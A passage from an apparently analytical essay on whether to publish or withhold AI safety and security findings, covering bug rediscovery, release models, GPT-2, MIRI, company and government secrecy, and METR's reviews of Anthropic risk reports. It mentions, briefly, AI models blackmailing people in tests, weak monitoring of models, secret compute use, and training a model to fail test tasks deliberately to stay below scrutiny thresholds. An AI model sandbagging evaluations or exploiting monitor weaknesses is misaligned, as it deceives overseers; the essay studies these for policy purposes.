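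Simecek and colleagues gave the models a big advantage by telling them which files to search. Even with this kind of help, stronger models did worse on another set of flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws linked to Mythos, an AI model known for finding bugs, while Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the results are better evidence about the flaws than about what AI can do now. When the cheap models in the first test also received a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 of the 95 flaws, and none found 11 others. Most of the easy flaws were in web applications, and most of the hard ones were in programs written in C, a language common in older and more basic software.

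Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 counts for flaws that AI finds, so the table has no yearly rate for them. Under the formula, though, a faster search sharply lowers the chance that a flaw stays hidden. If outsiders found half of the remaining hidden flaws each month, a flaw would have a one in 4,096 chance of staying hidden for a year.

The kernel is an extreme case, because anyone can read its code and many people are pointing similar tools at it. How long a dangerous ability stays exclusive to a new AI model depends on how long rivals take to build something as good. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in 2025. A company that finds its newest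 model can break into servers may therefore have only about half a year before others can download one that does the same. This is a rough guide, since the institute tested mainly on cyberattacks, and an attacker also needs the computers and skill to use the model.

### What repeating a result could cost

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory develops a test that detects when a model is deceiving its users, and the government classifies it. Four other friendly laboratories need the same test. Each assigns two researchers to the problem and takes two years on average to solve it, with the same chance of success each month until it does.

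The laboratories then spend an average of four researcher-years each, or 16 in total. If the first laboratory had published, each of the others might have needed three months to adapt the test to its own models, for a total of two researcher-years. Secrecy therefore causes 14 researcher-years of duplicated work. It also delays the safeguard by an average of 21 months at each laboratory, and people use the models without it in the meantime.

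Rediscovery times vary widely around the averages. With four laboratories searching, the first succeeds after six months on average, and the last after more than four years. If the first can publish the test, the other three can stop searching, and the total effort falls from 16 researcher-years to about five and a half. Any of the four could publish if a company had merely withheld the test, but under a born-secret rule each would have to keep searching until it found the test itself.

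In practice, publishing would save less than 14 researcher-years, because people don't always read what others publish. When the United States started publishing patent applications up to two years sooner, overlap between inventors' applications and earlier patents fell by only about a tenth. On the other hand, the example leaves out any further discoveries the other laboratories would have made with the test.

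A hostile laboratory with the same skill would also take two years, so secrecy would delay it about as much as it delayed each of the four friendly ones. Whether delaying both sides is worthwhile depends on what each would do with the test.

### Who can use a published finding

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to think about this trade-off. Publishing a finding can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to prevent misuse, often by very different amounts. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill and resources to apply it. The same questions apply to defenders, who also need a fix that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk.

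Suppose a researcher discovers that a common lock opens when tapped in a certain way. Publishing this mainly helps homeowners if burglars already know it, but mainly helps burglars for several years if they don't and the only remedy is to replace ten million locks.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote partly because AI researchers were borrowing their ideas about publication from computer security, where disclosure often favours defenders. They argued that researchers should not assume the same for AI. A software maker can send every user a corrected program, but no similar fix stops people from believing a convincing fake video. Their framework gives no weights for its factors, so two people can agree on all of them and still disagree about whether to publish.

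In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered several kinds of openness separately, including openness about source code, scientific ideas, safety techniques, and developers' goals. He expected most openness to do good in the short term, since more people could use and improve the technology. But he worried that if developers share their methods when they are close to very advanced AI, several of them will be nearly level, and one that slows down to make its system safe may lose the race. Sharing safety techniques has less of this drawback, and he thought it was plausibly good in both the short and the long term.

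This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a lead has time to stop for safety work. Both arguments depend on the leader using its lead for safety, which is doubtful for a company with impatient investors. Bostrom's division between safety techniques and other science is also hard to apply when one method is both.

### A model of whom withholding delays

In 2026, Commey built a mathematical model of whether a company should release the weights of an AI system that people could use for both attack and defence. The model's central step applies equally well to a research finding.

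The model has two groups that want the system but lack it: sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, and scattered defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. If the company withholds the system, each group will eventually get something just as good, by theft, by its own work or from a competitor. Each does so at its own constant rate, so the half-life formula applies to both.

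In Commey's main example, attackers get a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. After one year, the chance that attackers still lack one is e^(−0.95), or 39%, and for defenders it is e^(−0.70), or 50%. Releasing the system at the start would have given both groups access, and defenders would have gained more because they were more likely to go without otherwise. Withholding therefore favors whichever group gets substitutes faster, which Commey suspects is often the attackers.

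The result reverses if defenders are quicker than attackers to get a substitute. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 82 percentage points to the attackers' chance of having the system after a year and only 22 to the defenders'. The result can also reverse if the system is much more useful for attack than for defence. Release also gives nearly the full benefit of the system to a third group, opportunists, who have little skill and would hardly ever get a substitute on their own.

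One incident shows how restrictions can delay defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The company's staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with an open-weight model on their own computers. This is only one case, and nobody measured how long the blocked requests delayed them.

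A company can also give the system to selected defenders first and release it to everyone later. This creates a head start only if the defenders finish putting protections in place before the attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate *μ*, attackers get a substitute at rate *λ*, and the head start lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

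If defenders need about five months on average (*μ* = 2.5) and attackers about a year (*λ* = 0.95), a one-year head start works 70% of the time. If defenders instead need two years and attackers three months, it works only 11% of the time, and a longer one barely helps because the attackers have usually succeeded by then.

Commey then compared four policies, also accounting for the harm from opportunists, the benefits of wide use, and the fact that nobody can recall a released system. With the main set of numbers, the best policy was to give defenders a head start of about 20 months and then release the system with safeguards. Immediate release with safeguards was a close second, permanent restriction was third, and release with minimal restrictions was last.

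Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of inputs. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, permanent restriction in 18%, and minimal restrictions in 7%. The inputs are illustrative and the shares depend on the range of values Commey allowed, so the shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. Permanent restriction, for example, was best in 8% of combinations with a narrower range and 32% with a wider one. The model is most useful for showing what someone would need to measure before claiming that secrecy gains time.

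The model also assumes that each group progresses independently and steadily. It leaves out events that speed up everyone at once. The arrival of AI tools that find the same kernel flaw for several people in a day looks like such an event.

Commey and Bostrom would probably disagree about a method that makes models both more obedient and more useful. If rivals and defenders would all find it within a year or so, Commey's reasoning gives little ground for hiding it. Bostrom would also consider whether sharing it helps competitors catch up with a leader who might otherwise have slowed down. Commey's model can't be used to assess this, because it starts once the AI system exists and leaves out the race to build it. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework can't either, because it covers attackers and defenders, and a competitor may be neither.

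### A kernel flaw and a biological weapon

The models are easier to judge when applied to particular findings. A security flaw in the Linux kernel is among the easiest dangerous findings to fix, since the maintainers can often correct it within days and send the update to users.

At the old rates, keeping such a flaw secret while someone repaired it was sensible. If 12.7% of flaws were found again within a year, at a constant rate, an outsider had about a 3% chance of finding a given flaw during a 90-day delay. The real risk was higher because rediscoveries come early. Within three months, 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones had a second report. If outsiders now find half of the flaws within a month, the chance of rediscovery over 90 days is 87%. Even the seven days that the kernel's maintainers usually allow for private handling would carry a risk of about 15%.

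Shevlane and Dafoe's questions all point towards publishing the fix quickly, because attackers will soon know about the flaw anyway, the maintainers know what to do with a report, and the fix works. Under the kernel's new rules, Rudra explains, the person who finds a flaw posts the fix publicly but sends only the maintainers the code that triggers the flaw. Other programmers can then test the fix, which they couldn't do if the maintainers handled it privately.

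A software patch shows a skilled attacker where to look for the flaw it fixes. In the RAND collection, the median time from a known flaw to a working exploit was 22 days, which gave careful users time to update. AI has probably shortened that time, and many organisations still take months to install updates. Publishing therefore favours defenders who update quickly and may harm a hospital that doesn't.

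Biological weapons are much harder to defend against. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Suppose a company's testers got a model to produce complete, working instructions for a dangerous virus. The company could block those answers in its own model but not in similar ones that people had already downloaded, and a vaccine might take three years.

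The same reasoning favours secrecy here. Bostrom's case for openness about safety techniques doesn't extend to instructions for making a weapon. Novices would be very unlikely to work out the instructions themselves, so nearly all of their knowledge would come from publication. Most defenders couldn't use the details, and the few who could, such as vaccine developers and companies that make DNA to order, are easy to contact privately.

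How long the instructions would stay secret is less certain. If 5.76% of secrets were rediscovered each year, the instructions would have an 84% chance of staying hidden for the three years the vaccine takes. At 12.7% a year, the chance would fall to 67%. If AI shortened the half-life of secrets to six months, the chance would be one in 64. None of these rates comes from biology, and even the slower two may overstate how quickly others would find a result that also needs laboratory work. But even a 16% chance that secrecy fails is very high when a single rediscovery by the wrong person could start an epidemic, so the company would need to tell the vaccine developers at once.

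The company could also announce that its model had produced such instructions but keep the instructions secret. Other developers need to know this so they can test their own models, and a government needs to know it to decide whether to pay for the vaccine. The risk is that the announcement would show would-be attackers that the attempt is worth making, as the bird flu researchers' results did. But most developers and governments already suspect that models may have this ability, so attackers would probably learn less from a confirmation than the people who have to prepare would.

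## What AI researchers and companies have kept to themselves

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model that it considered too risky to release in full, although no government had told it to withhold anything. Voluntary decisions like this are the closest evidence on how secrecy affects AI safety work. They are milder than classification because they are easy to reverse and don't bind anyone else.

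### GPT-2

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 wrote fairly convincing prose, and the company worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. It published a paper on how GPT-2 worked but at first released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It released the 355-million version in May 2019, the 774-million version in August, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that waiting between releases gave the company time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also shared models with selected partners, and said in August that its plans for the largest version could still change depending on what partners found or whether people misused the 774-million version.

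Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (*OpenGPT-2*) released their own version of the largest model in August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement. They pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. The work took two master's students at Brown University, who had no background in language models, and about $50,000 of computing. The team had to assemble its own training text because OpenAI had kept its collection private.

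Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had tried to replicate GPT-2 earlier. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, his account from June 2019, describes long struggles with badly documented software. Leahy planned to publish the model but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and other researchers. His version later turned out to be much weaker than the original. Under a born-secret rule, he would have faced a threat of prosecution instead of having those conversations, and the rule would have covered the Brown students too.

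OpenAI therefore withheld the largest model for about six months. The last part of the delay, after the 774-million-parameter version was public, probably added little safety. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the models' writing was, and that version scored 6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for the largest. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate such models even if OpenAI didn't release them. The delay may have deterred some misuse, but it's more likely that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

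The delay could also have held back defenders, as in Commey's model. OpenAI found that programs that detect machine-written text became more accurate when trained on the output of larger models. But in May OpenAI had published a large collection of text written by all four versions, so anyone could train a detector on the largest model's output without having the model.

Some outsiders thought the caution was worthwhile as practice. Oren Etzioni, whose institute also released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating its own.

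GPT-2 is a better example of withholding a product than of withholding a finding. Because the paper was public, the replicators knew what to build and that it would work. They mainly lacked money, and the cost kept falling. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports that by May 2024 anyone could retrain the smallest version from scratch on a single rented server.

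### MIRI's closed research programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had studied Szilard's campaign in 2015, withheld ideas as well as products. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that its research would be nondisclosed by default. MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because release would help safety in a specific way.

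One reason was that MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI, which it hoped would be easier to understand and direct than neural networks. If it succeeded, other people could use the same insights to build more powerful systems without making them safe. Soares also wanted to spare his researchers the work of explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders.

The most unusual reason Soares gave was that he and his colleagues tended to flinch away from new ideas when they hadn't yet worked out whether the ideas might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where nothing would leave the room by default. Quist's catalogue of harms suggests the opposite, that secrecy discourages scientists and makes them talk less. Both could be right, since a few people who trust each other may brainstorm better in private, while a whole field still needs a way to compare results.

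In December 2020, MIRI announced that the programme had largely failed. Neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In early 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

MIRI did not blame secrecy for the failure, and the problem was so hard that an open programme might well have failed too. But MIRI has published few details of what it tried, so another group could spend years on the same approaches. MIRI may also have given up on an idea that an outsider could have made work, much as Malcolm Williamson at GCHQ wished for help from someone who knew more number theory. MIRI can at least release an old result if someone needs it, without a government's permission.

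### Two groups with the same interpretability method

In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working mostly outside the big companies, posted a paper on using sparse autoencoders to interpret language models. About three weeks later, the AI company Anthropic published its own study of the method. Neither group was trying to hide its work, so the episode gives some idea of how often people make the same discovery even without secrecy.

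Both groups were trying to solve the problem that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes the activity of the first:

1. Researchers run a lot of text through the language model and record how strongly its neurons respond, which gives a list of numbers *x* for each word or piece of a word.
2. The autoencoder turns *x* into a longer list of numbers *f*, one for each of many possible "features".
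3. It then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*, producing an approximation *x̂*.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity small:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

The first term is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second, scaled by λ, is a penalty for using features, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each piece of text with as few of them as possible.

Suppose two neurons respond with strengths 3 and 4. Feature A affects only the first neuron and feature B only the second, while feature C raises the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. The autoencoder could use 3 units of A and 4 of B, for a penalty of 7, or 5 units of C, for a penalty of 5. Both rebuild the response perfectly, so training favors C. If C is active only when the text is in Arabic, the researchers have found something they couldn't see by looking at either neuron alone. Anthropic's team found a feature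 for Arabic script, along with others for DNA sequences and legal language.

The three-week gap is a poor estimate of how soon outsiders would rediscover a classified method, because both groups started from the same public work. In 2022 Anthropic published a study of how models pack many features into few neurons. That December, Lee Sharkey, later a co-author of Cunningham's paper, and two colleagues posted early results from sparse autoencoders. If the government had classified that earlier work, each group would have had to find that starting point for itself.

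The two groups didn't waste much effort, either. Cunningham's group studied small, publicly available models with several layers, and Anthropic studied a simpler model of its own in more detail. Each result made the other more believable. Within a year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had applied the method to much larger models.

In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind publicly reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler methods at spotting harmful intent in users' requests, and that the team was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Other groups could consider this before committing years of work to the method. MIRI announced its failure without giving details this specific.

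### What companies leave unpublished

Companies publish a lot of safety research but also keep some internal. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 online essay, gathers accounts from current and former employees of the leading companies. Its author was confident that the companies hold work back but much less confident about why.

Accounts from OpenAI differ on how freely it publishes safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work goes unpublished and that it should publish more. French-Owen was describing mainly practical work, on problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research on extreme risks, but that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention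 to such risks. A former policy researcher said that approval had become harder to get, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution.

One Anthropic researcher said people there were "generally very free to publish things" but that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Another had said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything.

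According to the essay, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that authors had to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival ones. The embargo covers more than safety research, and the newspaper's article doesn't show how many safety papers it has delayed.

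An embargo does far less damage than permanent secrecy. In the earlier invented example, four friendly laboratories repeat a classified result. If the first laboratory instead published after six months, the duplicated work would fall from 14 researcher-years to about three, and the average delay from 21 months to under five. Classification with no firm end date would lose most of this benefit.

### Commercial motives and ordinary lack of time

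The essay suggests several reasons why executives might hold back safety work deliberately:

- Customers may prefer the one company that can make its models reliable.
- If governments tighten the rules, a company with a private method can comply before its rivals.
- A method may be too expensive to use, and publishing it would invite people to ask why the company doesn't use it.
- Describing an unsolved danger makes the company look bad.

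The first reason is weaker than it looks for the most serious risks. As a commenter on the essay argued, a customer gains almost nothing personally by choosing a supplier slightly less likely to cause a global catastrophe, because everyone on Earth shares that risk. But customers do care about everyday failures, and the same method may prevent both these and catastrophes. For example, a model that secretly uses computing power for unauthorised tasks costs money and is also a worrying sign about the future.

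Fear of bad publicity seems a more plausible reason for companies' secrecy. Another commenter noted that when Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people, many news articles vilified Claude. That gives other companies a reason to stay quiet about similar results. Companies have no equivalent of the American rule against classifying information just to prevent embarrassment, although their staff can leave and talk more freely than people with security clearances can.

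Self-driving car companies may offer a parallel. The essay describes interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues, published in April 2025, in which people in the industry treated safety data as a competitive advantage. One compared data to gold, and another said that cars from different companies in the San Francisco area "just collect the same data over and over." The second remark clearly describes duplicated work, but crash data are expensive to gather, while a short finding about language models may not be.

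The simplest explanation for most unpublished safety work is that publishing takes time. Researchers have to tidy the code, run extra experiments and write for readers who don't know the company's systems, while their colleagues want help with the next release. Some results also seem too small or too dependent on engineering to be worth a paper. The essay's author thinks these ordinary reasons probably account for most of the unpublished work.

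A fair estimate of the harm from classification would compare it with what companies publish now, rather than with a world where they publish everything. If a company would have left a result in an internal document anyway, classifying it adds less delay. It would still do some harm by stopping employees from passing on ideas informally, which is how breakthroughs tend to spread, according to a former member of OpenAI's technical staff.

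Nobody has measured how much safety work the companies withhold. The essay relies on a few conversations and public comments, and suggests tracking publication rates over time. That would be a start, though it would miss whatever researchers chose not to write up. Quicker ways to publish, such as short notes on early results, would address researchers' lack of time but not the commercial motives for withholding work.

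### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Companies can also share findings with each other without publishing them. In 2023 several leading developers set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing information about safety and security. In March 2025 companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to the most advanced AI. The capabilities of concern include acting autonomously.

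The published description doesn't appear to commit members to sharing remedies, such as alignment methods. If a member discovered that training on insecure code makes a model malicious, it might have to report this to the others as a vulnerability. If it then spent a year finding a training method that prevents the problem, it could apparently keep that method to itself. The warning would help the other members, but each would have to repeat the year's work.

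That division suits the companies. They all benefit when a rival avoids an accident that could bring regulation on the whole industry, but a good remedy can also be a selling point. It's a poor division for safety, because a remedy is often the less dangerous of the two to share.

The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how binding it is or whether anyone enforces it. A commenter on the essay asked how large the forum's staff and budget are, and pointed out that some industry bodies are powerful while others exist mainly for good publicity. Universities and smaller developers also need the information but aren't parties to the agreement.

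In a classified version, the government could require a company to pass on a remedy and punish anyone who leaked it. But every recipient would need clearance, and the many foreign researchers at American companies might not get it.

### What METR could see in Anthropic's reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared what a company tells the public about safety with what it knows privately. In March 2026 Anthropic let METR read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places.

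Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR staff reviewed the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they believed its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

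This is the most direct evidence here that withholding information can mislead people about safety. Someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way of finding out. But this was a single, fairly light review that relied entirely on Anthropic's own report.

Anthropic left at least some of the weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public version of its report to keep them out of search indexes and training data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is. These omissions protect the monitoring but also make it look better than it is. An outside reviewer can correct that impression without revealing the weaknesses, provided that the company lets the reviewer publish an unwelcome conclusion.

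Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments, and those changes didn't alter their conclusions. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement about examples they can't see.

A second review, in November, covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

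*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private reports on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speed-up was considerable but had not yet doubled its pace. Its private central estimate was a factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR used one of the company's indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it expressed more certainty than the company had.

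According to Brinsa, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for a related assessment of this speed-up. Other researchers can therefore read METR's conclusion but can't repeat its analysis.

Under classification, METR's staff could go to prison for describing the withheld material. A government could also suppress a report, as a company with a veto can. But an agency could copy the best part of the arrangement by letting cleared reviewers say publicly whether the withheld material changed their minds, and in which direction.

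### Whether interpretability helps build stronger models

The main argument for withholding interpretability research is that people who understand a model better can also improve it. Suppose researchers discover that a model's answer is usually fixed halfway through its calculations. A safety team could check that halfway point for signs of deception, but an engineer could cut some of the later steps and run the model for less money. A rival that read the published finding could then afford to build a larger model.

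Interpretability research has helped developers improve language models to some extent. In 2022, researchers designing an alternative kind of language model tested whether candidates could continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in a text, an ability Anthropic's interpretability researchers had traced to particular parts of existing models. The tests helped the designers find and fix a weakness in their approach, but the result didn't transform the industry.

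Alignment methods can also help companies build more capable AI. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a technique that researchers developed for alignment. It also made language models much easier to use, which brought in customers and money for building stronger ones. Research on how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check has a similar effect, because better supervision also helps train more capable models. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep this research private.

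Some researchers argue that nearly all effective alignment work advances capabilities, because being able to steer a powerful system is itself a powerful ability. If that were true, researchers could not withhold only the dangerous part of their work, and a rule against publishing anything that improves models would cover most alignment research.

A company that hides a technique can still use it to speed up AI, so secrecy only affects who benefits. Someone like Aschenbrenner may want this, if the company is careful and spends its lead on safety. The argument for secrecy is a much weaker reason to trust a company that uses a hidden technique to build a stronger model and releases that model a month later.

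Whether to publish a paper should depend on how much it would help safety teams compared with capability teams. If it would save safety teams a year and capability teams a week, publishing it looks sensible, but often nobody can estimate either number. Sparse autoencoders have been public for three years, and it is hard to point to a major advance in capabilities that came from them. They may be unusual, though, and a method that explained models much more completely could also be useful to people who don't care about safety.

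### Safety papers as training data

The other argument for withholding research is that language models can learn from it, a problem that never arose with ciphers or reactors. Models learn from enormous amounts of online text, including papers about how to test them. In 2025 Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes brought up details of fictional scenarios from the company's published safety experiments. If a model has learned about a test, the test may be less useful for predicting how it would behave elsewhere.

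Models might also pick up behaviour from descriptions of AI in their training text, which the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". For example, a model may become more likely to deceive people if the text is full of claims that AI systems do. Turner suggests filtering the training data. He doesn't conclude that pessimists should stop writing, and doubts that their silence would make much difference among trillions of words.

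Filtering has a big advantage over secrecy, because it keeps a paper from models without keeping it from people. A laboratory could remove safety papers from its training data while its staff and everyone else kept reading them. Authors can also add a marker to a document to ask developers not to train on it. But every developer has to choose to respect the marker, and people discuss an important paper in news articles, forums and other papers, most of which won't carry it.

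Classification would limit those copies much more effectively, but it would be drastic, because it would shut out thousands of human researchers to keep a document away from machines. Classification also wouldn't help if a company trained a model on its own internal files, so even a secret project would need to control its training data.

It seems reasonable for researchers to explain what kind of misbehaviour they test for, how often models fail and how reliable the test is, but share the specific scenarios with only a few outside reviewers, much as a school can publish its syllabus and keep its exam questions private. Other groups could then build their own versions. This would duplicate some work, but several independent tests are useful for the same reason that two studies of sparse autoencoders were.

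### Solving the whole problem alone

A research group might also want to hide an alignment method that works but is incomplete. Suppose it makes models follow instructions much better but does nothing to stop them from deceiving their supervisors. Other companies might adopt it, conclude that they had solved alignment, and build a system they would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

The group can publish the method's flaws along with it, but this works only if readers take the flaws seriously. A company that has never believed in deceptive models won't be deterred by a warning that the method fails to prevent them. But such a company would probably have gone ahead without the method too, and then publishing it at least makes the system follow instructions.

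The stronger objection is that a group which hides its partial results has to finish the job by itself. Other researchers can't combine its half of a solution with theirs or point out that the first step was wrong. The Manhattan Project employed most of the leading experts in its field, and no AI safety group comes close to that. MIRI's experience is a discouraging example of a small team trying to make fundamental progress in private.

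Most people who favour withholding results would still share them with someone. A researcher who is unsure whether a result is dangerous could first show it to five or twenty people who are likely to spot a mistake or a misuse, and then decide whether to publish. She would get some of the criticism that a closed group lacks, although she will tend to choose friends who already agree with her. She also needs to be free to choose people for what they know, which she could not do if each of them first needed a security clearance.

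## What governments have kept secret about AI testing and code-breaking

The US government restricted several kinds of AI safety findings in 2026, mostly in the second half of the year, and classified only some of them. There is already some evidence of how outsiders reacted, but almost none about whether the secrecy kept anything from an enemy.

### Classified tests for AI models

Under Executive Order 14409, the Trump administration drew up benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set the scores above which a model counts as a concern. It classified both. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework for using them by its 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework is voluntary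 and gives the government a 30-day preview of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

The framework isn't classified, so officials never had to identify any damage publishing it could do. A developer that hasn't seen the draft can't tell how the government will judge its next model, which gives the three companies that reviewed it an advantage.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests. A model may do well on a published test because the answers were in its training data. If solving 60 tasks out of 100 brought extra scrutiny, a company that knew this could also train its model to fail a few tasks it would otherwise have solved, and the model would be nearly as dangerous as before. Criminals could also learn from detailed published results which attacks a model can already carry out for them.

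Few people can check a secret test for mistakes. In 2024 OpenAI asked programmers to review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a public test of how well models repair software. It threw out 68% of them for problems such as vague instructions or marking that rejected correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o model scored about twice as high on the remaining tasks.

Similar faults in a test of dangerous abilities would make models look safer than they are. Suppose a classified test has 100 hacking tasks, 15 of them are broken and impossible to solve, and the threshold is 70 solved tasks. A model that can solve 80% of the working tasks would score 68, below the threshold. Critics also object that the government both sets the standard and judges models by it, so if it approves a dangerous model, nobody else can examine the test that failed. Outside reviewers with clearances could reduce this problem without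 making the tasks public.

### The halt to federal test reports

The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has also stopped publishing its reports on them. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Its earlier reports gave buyers practical information. In September 2025, for example, it reported that AI agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. A company choosing a model could use that result without seeing the instructions.

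Congress started asking in August 2026 why the reports had stopped, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The White House didn't answer the reporter's specific questions about the centre.

The centre may be struggling to finish reports rather than keeping them secret. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and it has lost staff. In April it hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the job permanently since.

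Another, more worrying explanation is that officials may have suppressed reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that someone could alter or mute the findings to please AI companies, though others think the closer connection could bring the centre more money and attention. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials suppressed a missing report or nobody had time to write it.

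Britain's AI Security Institute kept publishing its findings. In July 2026 it estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, based mainly on tests of cyberattacks, which the classified American benchmarks also cover. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, so other researchers can look for faults in the method. Britain presumably keeps some results secret, but an agency can evidently hide its test tasks and still report overall scores.

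### Two companies find weaknesses in encryption

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and the problem lay in the underlying mathematics. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

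Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed part of this account. He said the discovery was new and valid, but agreed that it posed no immediate threat (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

Outsiders took years to repeat GCHQ's work on public-key encryption and IBM's attack on ciphers. The two organizations made their discoveries within months of each other. If they found the same weakness, others will probably find it soon too.

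When a second laboratory finds the same weakness, that is evidence the weakness is easy to find, and an example with invented numbers shows how strong the evidence can be. Suppose three leading laboratories look for a weakness, and each has a 10% chance of finding it if it is hard to find and a 60% chance if it is easy. We would never hear about a weakness that nobody found, so we should consider only the cases in which at least one laboratory succeeds. In those cases, at least one other laboratory also succeeds about 10% of the time if the weakness is hard to find and 69% of the time if it is easy. A second find therefore multiplies the odds that the weakness is easy to find by almost seven.

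Containment depends heavily on how hard the weakness is to find. If three foreign laboratories later become as capable as the first three, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 27% in the hard case and 94% in the easy case.

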